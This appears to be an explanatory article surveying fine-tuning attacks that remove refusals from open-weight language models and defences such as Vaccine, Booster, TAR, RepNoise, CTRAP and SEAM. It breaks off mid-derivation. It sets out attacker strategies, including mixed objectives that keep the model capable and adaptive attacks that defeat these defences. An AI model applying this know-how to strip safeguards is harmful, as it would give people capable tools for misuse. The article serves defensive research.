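# Fine-tuning attacks that restore harmful behaviour in defended open-weight language models while keeping them useful

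## What does it mean to attack a defended open-weight model by fine-tuning?

An open-weight model is a language model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download, run and retrain. Examples include Meta's Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models. Before release, developers usually train such models to refuse harmful requests. Malicious fine-tuning trains a released model further to make it comply with those requests. Researchers showed in 2023 that this is cheap and effective. Others have since proposed dozens of defences, according to *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark that tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Here, a defended model is one whose developer trained it before release to resist malicious fine-tuning.

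Fine-tuning attacks have become a more pressing concern as open models have improved. In October 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* described China's embrace of open weights, which researchers say is narrowing the capability gap with the United States. A company that hosts its own model can vet customers, filter inputs and outputs, and revoke access. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that none of these safeguards work once the weights are public, because users run the model themselves. The only protection left is whatever the developer built into the weights.

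### Fine-tuning, and why it undoes refusals so easily

Fine-tuning is ordinary training, continued. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to the next "token", a word or piece of one). The person doing the fine-tuning supplies requests paired with the answers they want, and adjusts the weights until the model finds those answers likely. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as a search for the change Δθ to the released weights θ that minimises

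Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where uᵢ is a user's request, sᵢ the standing instructions that come before it, and aᵢ the wanted answer. The quantity −log p is the prediction loss. It is zero if the model is certain of the answer and grows without limit as the answer becomes less likely. Gradient descent lowers the loss by working out, for every weight at once, which small change would reduce it fastest, making that change, and repeating. Nothing in the procedure depends on whether the answers are good ones. An attacker need not even touch the original weights: low-rank adaptation, the method of *LoRA* (2021), freezes them and trains small added matrices instead, which for the largest version of GPT-3 meant 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters.

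The attack takes few examples and little money because refusal training usually suppresses a harmful ability without removing it. The model acquired the ability in pretraining on an enormous body of text, and refusal training mostly teaches it when to decline. In an early demonstration, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on small sets of harmful examples, posed 330 harmful instructions, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the share of answers rated 5, the most harmful, rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after ten examples and to 80.3% after fifty. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that they tuned through OpenAI's paid service, the share rose from 1.8% to 88.8% after ten examples, at a cost of under 20 cents. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training had made "relatively surface-level changes".

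Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, found much the same in eight chat models from five organisations. The models answered between 0% and 25.5% of forbidden questions before fine-tuning, and between 98.0% and 99.5% after fine-tuning on 100 examples. The 200 test questions came from three categories of harm that were absent from the training examples. When the team translated the questions into Chinese and French, a Llama-2 model trained only on English examples still answered more than 90% of them. Because the training examples didn't cover these topics, the models must already have had the knowledge to answer, and fine-tuning removed their tendency to refuse.

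The same seems to be true of models with purpose-built defences. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, obtained harmful answers from models carrying two recent defences without doing any fine-tuning at all, although one of the two held up a good deal better than the other. This puts a ceiling on what most defences can hope to do: they guard knowledge that is still in the weights. (If a developer had kept the relevant knowledge out of pretraining in the first place, an attacker would have to teach it, and a handful of examples would probably not be enough.)

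### The attacker moves second

The defender trains a defence into the model and publishes the weights, and can do nothing further after that. The attacker then downloads the weights, reads whatever the defender has published about the defence, and chooses the training data, the objective and the attack budget, meaning how much data and training to use. If the first attempt fails, the attacker can return to the original weights and try something else.

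*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer cannot win by training the defence for longer, because the attacker chooses a training budget after the developer has finished. The protection therefore has to hold at budgets larger than any the developer tried. The paper surveys fifteen defences and finds that every one relies on a limited picture of the attacker, such as a short simulated attack that the developer runs during training, and that nothing enforces the protection once the weights are released.

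Defences still have to assume some limit on the attacker, because someone with unlimited money could ignore the released model and train a harmful one from scratch. A defence can only make the released model more expensive to misuse, ideally more expensive than the alternatives. A claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" therefore means little without a stated attack budget.

### What counts as a successful attack

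The attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still good at things. Two losses make this precise. The harmful loss, L_h, is the model's average prediction loss on harmful answers to harmful requests; when it is low, the model produces such answers readily. The capability loss, L_c, is the average prediction loss on benign tasks; when it is low, the model is still useful. An attack succeeds if it reaches weights at which

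L_h ≤ τ_h and L_c ≤ τ_c

for thresholds τ_h and τ_c that the tester sets in advance. Both conditions have to hold for the same set of weights. A training run that yields a useful model early on and a harmful one later, with no overlap, has not succeeded.

Neither threshold has a natural value. A sensible way to set them is to run the same attack on the model without its defence and check whether the defended model ends up about as harmful and about as capable as the undefended one. The losses are also proxies for harmfulness and capability, since a model can assign high probability to a given set of harmful answers and still write poor ones of its own. Experiments therefore usually report a harm score, which is a judge's rating of the model's own answers, along with accuracy on standard capability tests.

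A successful attack must also keep the model capable, mainly because serious misuse takes skill. Yang and colleagues observe that writing malicious software requires programming expertise and that writing convincing fake news requires a grasp of history and culture. Someone with such aims would do better with a weaker model that works than with one that has stopped refusing but can no longer reason or write a coherent paragraph. Zloczower and colleagues recorded a case close to this when they attacked a version of Qwen3-8B carrying a defence called VAA. As training went on, the model's harm score, on the 0-to-1 scale of an automated judge called StrongREJECT, rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, still higher than at release. Over the whole run, its average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests fell from 0.455 to 0.255, about what guessing would earn on questions with four options, which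 left it broken for most purposes.

So a defender can make the attack fail in two ways. An anchoring defence tries to keep L_h high during harmful fine-tuning. A self-destruction defence lets L_h fall but tries to make L_c rise at the same time.

Early attackers did not have to train for usefulness, because undefended models mostly stayed capable without it. Yang and colleagues used a harmful-only attack, which trains on harmful examples alone and minimises only L_h. They then tested the models on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. No model's average fell by more than a point, and a few rose slightly. But a defence can be designed to wreck a model that is fine-tuned this way. An attacker who knows about such a defence can train for usefulness as well, by minimising L_h + λL_c, where L_c is the capability loss and λ sets how much weight it gets. The added term is called the benign-retention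 term, and the full sum is called a mixed objective.

Benign data can itself weaken refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on Alpaca, a widely used set of harmless instructions, the share of answers rated most harmful rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A tester who adds benign examples to an attack and gets more harmful answers therefore cannot assume that preserved capability is the reason.

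### Benign data in a fine-tuning service

Much of the research on harmful fine-tuning concerns a different setting, and the two are easy to confuse because both mix benign and harmful data. In a fine-tuning service, a customer uploads a dataset and the provider runs the training on its own machines. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, describe the uploaded data as a mixture,

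D_user = (1 − p) D_B + p D_H

where D_B is data for a real task, such as sorting customer emails, D_H is harmful data, and p is the harmful fraction. The attacker controls the upload and nothing else.

Formally, this resembles the mixed objective, since training on the mixture also minimises a weighted sum of a benign loss and a harmful one, but the benign data serves a different purpose. In the service, it is there partly to hide the attack. The harmful examples are few enough to escape notice, and the finished model does its stated task so well that a provider who checks only the task sees nothing wrong. An attacker who holds the weights has nobody to hide from and uses the benign examples to keep general ability intact, perhaps against a defence built to destroy it. This attacker can make them as large a part of the training as that requires.

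After the original model is trained, the provider of a fine-tuning service can also screen uploads, test the fine-tuned model before handing it over, or add its own safety examples. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples with 100 harmful ones to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of answers given the highest harmfulness rating fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still well above the 1.8% measured before fine-tuning. An attacker with the weights would leave the safety examples out.

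If a defence withstands a fine-tuning service customer whose data contains a small fraction of harmful examples, that is weak evidence that it would protect an open-weight model. The customer does not choose the optimiser, the objective or the length of training, as an attacker with the weights can. Some defences also cannot be fully applied to open weights. Zloczower and colleagues note that Antibody, one of the fifteen methods in their survey, includes a stage that reweights the customer's examples during fine-tuning, which only a provider could do.

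### Testing against someone who knows the defence

The standard for judging these defences comes from earlier work on the security of image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that a classifier gets wrong because of changes too small for a person to notice. Attackers find these images by gradient descent, as in fine-tuning, but they change the image's pixels instead of the model's weights. Defences against adversarial examples have a poor record. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference and found that seven worked by disrupting the gradient. This made the usual attack fail, but the adversarial examples still existed. With adapted attacks, which for instance replaced a step that had no usable gradient with a smooth approximation, they broke six of the seven defences completely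 and the other partly.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned this experience into rules in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. A defence should come with a threat model that states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It should assume the attacker has complete knowledge, in line with Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century maxim of cryptography that a system must stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. The defence should be tested against an adaptive attacker, who chooses the attack in light of the defence. They consider tests against anyone else "of very limited utility". For open weights, it is hard to see how one could assume a weaker attacker, since the attacker has the model on disk.

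By 2020 nearly all new image defences came with some adaptive test, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past all thirteen defences they examined. Developers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen. Similarly, adding one standard mixed-objective attack to every evaluation of fine-tuning defences would help, but a defence that passed it could still fail against an attack designed for that defence.

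The same pattern has since appeared with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its refusals) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model reads). The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but over 95% of adapted ones. These attackers were searching for text, where gradients are an unreliable guide because words cannot change by tiny amounts. A fine-tuning attacker probably has an easier search, because weights can be changed by tiny amounts.

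These results don't show that every defence must fail. The 2018 study did not refute the claims made for adversarial training, which trains a classifier on images altered by the attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still rates the method as robust in practice, though hard to scale and poor at handling kinds of attack it was not trained on. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the threat model claimed for that defence. By that standard, an attack with a mixed objective does not refute a developer's claim to resist harmful-only attacks of a stated size, but it does show that such resistance gives little protection to anyone releasing weights.

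Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with the simplest attack and adding terms to the loss only when it fails, so a tester should not use the mixed objective by default. Adding the benign-retention term is justified when a harmful-only attack has failed in a way the term could plausibly fix. The clearest case is when the attack made the model harmful but also left it no longer useful.

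## How do some defences try to stop harmful fine-tuning from making progress?

An anchoring defence has to keep the harmful loss, L_h, high during an attack, or at least slow its fall until the attacker's budget runs out. Nearly all of these defences change the objective of safety training. Ordinary safety training minimises an alignment loss, L_align, which is the average prediction loss on safe answers (mostly refusals) to harmful requests. The resulting model refuses with the weights its developer publishes, but it may not refuse after someone changes them.

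Researchers have tried to make refusals survive small changes to the model, to disrupt how the model processes harmful text internally, and to simulate the attack during training.

### Making refusals survive small changes

Fine-tuning adds some change δ to the released weights θ. Suppose the alignment loss stayed low for every change up to a certain size. Then a fine-tuning run that moved the weights no further than that could not remove the refusals. As a training objective:

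min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ) ]

Here ‖δ‖ is the length of the change, ρ is the greatest length the developer guards against, L_c is the capability loss and λ sets how much that loss counts. The inner maximisation finds the most damaging change within the limit. The outer minimisation searches for weights at which even that change does little damage, and the λL_c term penalises weights that are stable but make the model useless. The developer chooses this λ, which is unrelated to the λ in an attacker's mixed objective.

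Nobody can try every small change to a model with billions of weights, so developers approximate. Over short distances the loss is close to a straight slope:

L_align(θ + δ) ≈ L_align(θ) + δ · ∇L_align(θ)

The loss rises fastest along the gradient ∇L_align(θ), so the worst change of length ρ is in that direction. Each training step moves the weights that way, works out how to lower the loss from there, and applies that correction to the original weights. This technique is called sharpness-aware minimisation and was originally developed to help models cope with new data.

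*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) applied it to unlearning, which trains a model to lose specific knowledge. A "forget" loss therefore replaces L_align. The model was tested on biosecurity questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to weapons. After an attacker retrained it on 20 examples of the forgotten material, it got 70% of the questions wrong, compared with 57% for the same unlearning method without the extra step. After retraining on 60 examples, the error rates were 45% and 37%.

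Vaccine, an earlier defence, perturbs something other than the weights. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, looked at hidden embeddings, the vectors that each layer of the model passes on to the next. They found that fine-tuning on partly harmful data shifts the embeddings of the original safety examples, and that more harmful data shifts them further. The link to the weights is simple. If a layer computes Wx from an input x, then after fine-tuning it computes (W + ΔW)x, which is the old output plus a shift of ΔWx. Vaccine adds artificial shifts during safety training and chooses them to do as much damage as possible:

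ε_l = ρ ∇_l L_align / ‖∇L_align‖

Here ε_l is the shift added to the output of layer l, and ∇_l L_align is the gradient of the alignment loss with respect to that output. The denominator is the length of all the layers' gradients taken together, which keeps the total shift at size ρ. One pass through the model finds the shifts. A second pass applies them and trains the weights to produce the safe answer despite them. This extra pass doubles the training time. Vaccine has no separate capability term.

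Huang and colleagues assumed the attacker was a customer of a fine-tuning service. In their main test, the customer uploaded 1,000 examples of a benign task, classifying sentences as positive or negative, with up to 20% harmful examples mixed in. The harm score was the share of answers to 500 unseen harmful instructions that a moderation model labelled unsafe. The moderation model came from the makers of BeaverTails, a public dataset of harmful questions with safe and unsafe answers. Most of the studies below also use this dataset. When 5% of the examples were harmful, Llama-2-7B's harm score was 42.8% with Vaccine and 52.6% with ordinary safety training. At 20%, the scores were 56.6% and 60.0%. Accuracy on the benign task fell by about one point on average.

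These gains are modest and start from a poor baseline, with the Vaccine model having a harm score of 42.4% even when the upload contained nothing harmful. The benefit also shrank as the harmful share of the upload grew. Huang and colleagues reply that large harmful shares are less common because a provider's screening would catch them, but this does not apply to open weights. Raising ρ from the smallest to the largest value tried reduced the harm score from 54.4% to 44.2%, but also reduced task accuracy from 94.4% to 89.0%.

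Three later defences vary this idea. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced VAA, which Zloczower and colleagues attacked in Qwen3-8B. VAA uses a trial attack to separate the refusals a model loses easily from the sturdier ones. It then perturbs the weights and concentrates training on whichever group is doing worse. When 10% of the uploaded data was harmful, VAA cut the average harm score across four customer tasks from 34.5% to 24.8%, as measured by the same moderation model.

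*LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defends a model without extra training. It takes the difference between the model's weights before and after safety training, isolates the few strongest directions in that difference, and pushes the weights further along them, into a region where refusals proved less sensitive to change. After fine-tuning on a small, purely harmful dataset, the model complied with 9% of harmful requests, compared with 63% without LoX, according to a GPT-based judge. After an attack that trains the model to adopt a new identity, it still complied with 42%, down from 84%.

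In *AntiDote*, Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2026) train a model against a second neural network instead of a single worst-case step. The second network reads the model's activations and proposes harmful low-rank changes to its weights, and they train the model to keep preferring safe answers with those changes in place. They report up to 27.4% more robustness than earlier defences across 52 attacks, but these include jailbreak prompts as well as changes to the weights, so the figure is hard to read as a result about fine-tuning.

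### Scrambling the model's handling of harmful text

RepNoise (representation noising) targets the harmful knowledge that refusal training leaves in the model. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a shift from keeping outputs superficially safe to removing usable information from inside the model.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, train the model to minimise

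L_c(θ) + α D(Z_h, N) − β L_h(θ)

The first term keeps the loss on harmless text low. In the middle term, Z_h is the model's activations (its internal numerical states) when it reads harmful text, N is random Gaussian noise, and D measures how far apart their distributions are. Making D small makes the activations look like noise. The last term has a minus sign, so minimising the whole expression raises the loss on harmful text. The constants α and β set the weights of the middle and last terms.

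It might seem enough to raise L_h directly. The trouble is that the last few layers can do this on their own, by refusing to turn a perfectly good internal representation into words, and a short fine-tuning run can then reconnect them. Rosati and colleagues justify the noise term with a result from information theory:

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

X is the harmful input, Z the activations it produces and Y the output computed from them. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The output cannot contain more information about the input than the activations do, so if the activations are pure noise, the later layers receive no information about the input. In practice the team cannot compute mutual information for a large model, so they use samples to estimate how far the activations are from noise and reduce that distance layer by layer.

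The tests of the RepNoise defence assume an attacker who holds the weights and fine-tunes only on harmful examples. The attacks trained Llama-2-7b-chat on 1,000 or 10,000 BeaverTails examples at three strengths, and a classifier trained on the same dataset scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the RepNoise model's ended between 0.08 and 0.13. The RepNoise model scored 0.45 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, compared with 0.46 without the defence.

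Two further tests suggest that the defence worked because of its depth. Removing the noise term from the objective let harmfulness rise to between 0.26 and 0.77. Freezing the ten earliest layers during the defence training, so that only later layers could change, gave the attacked model a harmfulness score of 0.72 or 0.73, no better than an undefended model under a strong attack.

Rosati and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on one of five harmless writing tasks, such as turning structured data into sentences, before running a 1,000-example harmful attack. With four of the tasks, the RepNoise model scored 0.08 or lower after the attack. With the fifth it scored 0.27, and the team warned that harmless training might be able to undo the defence. The undefended model also became easier to attack, scoring 0.55 to 0.75, compared with 0.47 after the same attack alone. Because the benign stage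 came before the harmful one, the test doesn't show what happens when an attacker trains for both at once.

The main weakness is reliance on the developer's examples of harm. RepNoise scrambles activations on harmful text that the developer supplies. It held up against five categories of harm left out of the defence training, with scores no higher than 0.14, but those examples still came from BeaverTails. An attack with a different set of harmful questions broke it, as did stronger attacks on the original data after a thorough search for good settings. An attacker can choose both the data and the settings, and Rosati and colleagues say that defenders are unlikely to have examples that closely match an attacker's.

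### Rehearsing the attack

The developer can also run a small attack during training and penalise the model when it succeeds. (CTRAP, a self-destruction defence, simulates an attack too, but to a different end.) Booster does this with a single step. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, minimise

L_align(θ) + λ[L_h(θ) − L_h(θ′)], where θ′ = θ − α ∇L_h(θ) / ‖∇L_h(θ)‖

θ′ denotes the weights the model would have after one step of harmful fine-tuning of length α. The term in brackets is therefore the progress an attacker would make in that step, and λ sets how heavily the developer penalises it.

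To see what the penalty does, apply the straight-slope approximation again. The step moves the weights by θ′ − θ, so

L_h(θ′) ≈ L_h(θ) + (θ′ − θ) · ∇L_h(θ)

= L_h(θ) − α ∇L_h(θ) · ∇L_h(θ) / ‖∇L_h(θ)‖

= L_h(θ) − α‖∇L_h(θ)‖

because the product of a vector with itself is its length squared. Substituting this into the bracket leaves

L_h(θ) − L_h(θ′) ≈ α‖∇L_h(θ)‖

To first order, Booster penalises the size of the harmful gradient. If the gradient has length 2, a step of length 0.1 lowers the harmful loss by about 0.2. If Booster shrinks the gradient to length 0.5, the same step lowers the loss by only about 0.05. Fan and colleagues use the same first-order approximation to derive a gradient-size penalty from sharpness-aware minimisation, so the two families of defence are more similar than they appear.

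The penalty targets the steepness of the harmful loss, not its value. In Booster's own tests, the defended model started with a relatively low harmful loss that fell slowly, while the ordinary model's loss started high and quickly dropped below it. A gradient that is small where the attacker starts also may not be small elsewhere. Common optimisers rescale the gradient, so a small one does not shorten the attacker's steps by much. The early steps barely reduce the harmful loss, but they keep moving the weights, which may eventually leave the area where the loss is flat.

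Huang and colleagues assumed the same kind of attacker as in the Vaccine study and used the same moderation model to score responses to 1,000 test instructions. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest from a sentiment task, Llama-2-7B had a harm score of 8.3% with Booster and 33.7% with ordinary safety training. For Qwen2-7B, the scores were 1.6% and 25.5%. Booster did not reduce accuracy on the benign task.

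Booster's protection weakened as the attacker uploaded more data. With the harmful share fixed at 10%, increasing the upload from 500 to 2,500 examples raised Booster's harm score from 3.8% to 50.9%, while the ordinary model's rose from 13.6% to 75.3%. The protection also depended on the benign task. When the benign data came from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, Booster's harm score was 36.7%, compared with 40.7% for the ordinary model. General instructions are closer than sentiment labels to what an attacker would use to keep a model useful, but this is one result and the tasks differ in other ways.

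Booster was also sensitive to how it was set up. It worked well with 50 harmful examples for the rehearsal, but with 20 the harm score was 54.0%. Making the simulated step five times its default length raised the score to 72.4%, far higher than without the defence.

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, rehearses a longer attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, begin with a model that already has some ordinary safeguard, then alternate between an inner loop that attacks and an outer loop that defends:

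1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At points along that run, measure a tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, on harmful examples that the simulated attacker did not train on. L_TR is low when the safeguard has survived.
3. Add up the gradients of L_TR from those points and use them to adjust the original weights, along with a term that preserves general ability.
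4. Throw the copy away and start again from the adjusted weights.

In symbols, the outer loop minimises

λ_TR E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) is the set of weights a simulated attack produces, E is the average over the attacks used in training, and the two λs are weights. L_retain combines the prediction loss on benign text with a penalty for letting the model's activations on that text drift from where they began. An exact gradient would have to trace how each of the 64 attack steps depends on θ, which is too expensive. Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as a fixed displacement added to θ and ignore that dependence.

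The team first tried setting L_TR to the attacker's loss with its sign reversed, but the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode for only the first few steps of the attack. The loss then dropped, and the attack proceeded as usual. For restricting knowledge, they therefore rewarded high entropy, which means the attacked model spreads its probability evenly over possible next words. This kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack. For refusals, they used a loss that is low when the attacked model still ranks a refusal above a harmful answer.

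The attacker in the TAR tests has the weights and can fine-tune them for a limited number of steps, usually 500. On knowledge restriction, an undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 70.5% of WMDP's biosecurity questions correctly, where guessing would earn 25%. Across 26 different attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while models with four other safeguards recovered to between 61.3% and 66.0%. In chemical security and cybersecurity, the TAR model stayed within four points of chance. However, TAR reduced general ability, lowering accuracy on the unrelated parts of MMLU by an average of 10.6 points across the three domains.

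TAR did much less to protect refusals, the safeguard that most malicious fine-tuning targets. After five attacks, harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set of test cases, succeeded on average 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% without it. (The paper's text gives 61.7% for TAR, but its results table gives 63.9%.) Before any attack, the TAR model was less safe than the original, with a success rate of 31.4% against 14.7%. It scored 6.3 on MT-Bench, which rates conversation on a ten-point scale, while the original model scored 8.1.

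Benign data played a larger part in TAR's development than in the other defences. Early versions failed against attacks that combined separate stages of benign and harmful training, so the team added a benign-then-harmful attack to the rehearsals. Average biosecurity accuracy after two-stage attacks then fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. According to the paper, the final tests used the reverse order, with harmful training first. In either order, the attacker pursues one goal at a time rather than a mixed objective. Purely benign training weakened the defence only slightly. Fine-tuning on economics texts raised accuracy on economics questions by five points and biosecurity accuracy by two.

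Tamirisa and colleagues also report that when TAR kept the forbidden knowledge out of reach, the attacked model did badly on ordinary questions too. Part of TAR's success may therefore be more like self-destruction than anchoring. They consider this loss of general ability acceptable because "the responsibility falls on the attacker to preserve it after tampering". An attacker who uses a mixed objective tries to do this by adding a benign-retention term.

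### What the training leaves uncovered

All of these methods protect the model near its released weights or along paths like those the developer simulated. In the perturbation methods the limit is explicit, since ρ bounds the change, and the straight-slope shortcut means that training checks only one direction per step within that bound. RepNoise depends on the attacker's text resembling the developer's. For TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues found that longer simulated attacks kept the harmful loss high for longer in real ones, well past the 64 steps simulated. In repeated 1,000-step attacks, the loss held steady for the first 500 steps, then varied with the order of the training examples.

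Tests of one team's defence by another team show how much these limits matter. The Booster and VAA studies used nearly the same test, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the same four benign tasks, 10% harmful data and the same moderation model. However, the Booster team's attacker trained small added matrices, as in low-rank adaptation, while the VAA team's attacker trained all the weights. The table gives the average harm score over the four tasks.

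| Safety training | Attack on small added matrices | Attack on all weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.0% | 34.5% |
| RepNoise | 28.1% | 32.9% |
| Vaccine | 25.2% | 31.3% |
| Booster | 14.6% | 34.8% |
| VAA | not tested | 24.8% |

Booster halved the harm score in its original tests but made no difference in the other team's. The two teams also used different amounts of safety data and different training settings, so we can't attribute the difference to the choice of weights alone. But a defence that depends on which weights the attacker trains, or on the training settings, is fragile. RepNoise did no better when Tamirisa and colleagues attacked it with a harmful dataset they chose. The success rate of harmful requests reached 74.5%, about the same as for a model with ordinary refusal training, although the two were built on different base models. Zloczower and colleagues later reported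 that such protection erodes under continued training.

None of the methods comes with a proof that covers the rest of parameter space (the set of all possible weights). Rosati and colleagues do offer a theorem that the starting weights least likely to lead to a harmful model are those whose activations carry the least information about harmful inputs. The theorem gives a reason to prefer some starting weights over others, but it doesn't establish how close RepNoise gets to the ideal or how large a budget an attacker would need to overcome the defence.

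No proof could show that unlimited training will never turn a model protected by these defences into one that is both harmful and useful. Yang and colleagues showed for eight chat models that fine-tuning an undefended model on harmful answers usually makes it harmful and leaves it capable. The defended model has the same architecture as its undefended reference, so some change δ to the released weights would produce the weights of the fine-tuned reference, and the defence can only make those weights harder to reach.

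## How do other defences make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model?

A self-destruction defence makes the capability loss, L_c, rise whenever fine-tuning lowers the harmful loss, L_h. If the defence works, the attacker gets a model that no longer refuses harmful requests but gives incoherent answers.

### The first self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, introduced the name. They wanted a model that would help with desired tasks but give an attacker no head start on a harmful one. They defined the head start as

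max over f of M(f(θ, D_n)) − max over f of M(f(θ_r, D_n))

Here M measures performance on the harmful task, D_n is a set of n training examples, θ is the released weights and θ_r is a set of random weights. Each f is one way of fine-tuning, and the maximum represents an attacker who tries many and keeps the best. If the difference is zero or less, the attacker would do at least as well starting from random weights.

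Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), rehearses the attack during training, much as TAR later did. It minimises

L_d(θ) − (1/K) Σ_k L_h(θ_k)

where L_d is the loss on the desired task and θ_k is the weights after k steps of a simulated attack. The second term pushes up the harmful loss that an attacker would reach. The first is there to "prevent unlearning of the entire network". So, despite the name, nothing in MLAC makes the model worse at its ordinary job when someone fine-tunes it for a harmful one. Zloczower and colleagues accordingly class it as an anchoring defence.

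Henderson and colleagues ran a small experiment with BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and professional biographies in which they had replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their". They wanted the model to identify each person's profession but resist being trained to identify their gender. The simulated attacker could try 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings, but the MLAC model learned to identify gender about as poorly as a randomly initialised model, whatever the amount of data. An older method, which removed gender information without rehearsing an attack, made no visible difference. Rehearsing attacks of 16 steps was enough to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps, and the model could still classify professions.

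Professions and gender are separate labels, and the defender knew in advance which one to block. In a chat model, harmful and harmless tasks are less clearly separate, because a harmful answer uses much of the same language and reasoning as a harmless one.

### Training the model to collapse after a harmful step

In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that any attempt to remove only the harmful part will fail because of this overlap. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B models protected by RepNoise or another unlearning defence on 500 harmful examples. Both defences limited harm at first, but after about 400 steps the models were roughly as harmful as an undefended one. They attributed this to the models' general ability to learn, which the defences had left intact, and decided to target that ability.

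They first define a collapse loss, the average over ordinary dialogue of

−log p(e | context; θ)

where e is one fixed token, the word "error". This loss is low when the model predicts "error" whatever came before. CTRAP, short for "collapse trap", then minimises

L_align(θ) + λ L_collapse(θ′), where θ′ = θ − α∇L_h(θ)

CTRAP's alignment loss covers helpful answers as well as refusals, so the released model has to respond normally. θ′ denotes the parameters the model would have after one step of harmful fine-tuning. Booster simulates a similar step and penalises the attacker's progress, whereas CTRAP trains the model to be broken at θ′.

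The straight-slope approximation shows how both can be true of one set of weights:

L_collapse(θ′) ≈ L_collapse(θ) − α ∇L_h(θ) · ∇L_collapse(θ)

The first term on the right has to stay high because a model that talks normally rarely predicts "error". Training can therefore lower the left side only by making the product of the two gradients large and positive, which means aligning the direction that makes the model more harmful with the direction that makes it repeat "error". But CTRAP checks only one step, and a real attack takes hundreds of steps.

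Yi and colleagues assumed an attacker who uses a fine-tuning service. They fine-tuned three models on 100 to 500 harmful examples, then used the BeaverTails moderation model to label the answers to 1,000 unseen harmful instructions. After 500 examples, the harm score was 11.3% with CTRAP and 65.5% without it for Gemma2-9B, 1.6% and 36.7% for Qwen2-7B, and 30.7% and 52.6% for Llama2-7B. With CTRAP, Llama2-7B had scored 2.7% after 300 examples, so its protection weakened between 300 and 500 examples.

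CTRAP did little harm to legitimate fine-tuning. Average accuracy after training on sentiment, news and mathematics tasks stayed within one percentage point of the undefended models'. But the main experiments did not measure capability after a harmful attack, which would be the most direct evidence of collapse. The paper instead provides a plot of the collapse loss and a handful of sample answers that begin with a few ordinary words and then repeat "error". The plot is hard to interpret because the paper describes the loss as rising during harmful fine-tuning, but by the paper's formula it should fall as the model collapses. It is therefore unclear whether the Llama model that scored 30.7% was still useful.

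The length of the simulated step also mattered a lot. In a test with 100 harmful examples, the harm score was 2.2% at the chosen length, 12.2% when the step was a tenth as long and 10.5% when it was ten times as long. These runs appear to use Llama2-7B, which scored 13.0% without the defence after the same number of examples.

### Setting the gradients against each other

SEAM, the defence that Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, propose, links harm and capability without simulating an attack. Write g_h for the gradient of the harmful loss and g_c for the gradient of the capability loss. SEAM adds the cosine of the angle between them to the training objective:

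cos(g_h, g_c) = g_h · g_c / (‖g_h‖ ‖g_c‖)

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Minimising it pushes the gradients to point in opposite directions.

Now suppose an attacker takes one step of size η to reduce the harmful loss, moving the weights from θ to θ − ηg_h. To first order,

L_h(θ − ηg_h) ≈ L_h(θ) − η‖g_h‖²

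L_c(θ − ηg_h) ≈ L_c(θ) − η g_h · g_c = L_c(θ) − η‖g_h‖ ‖g_c‖ cos(g_h, g_c)

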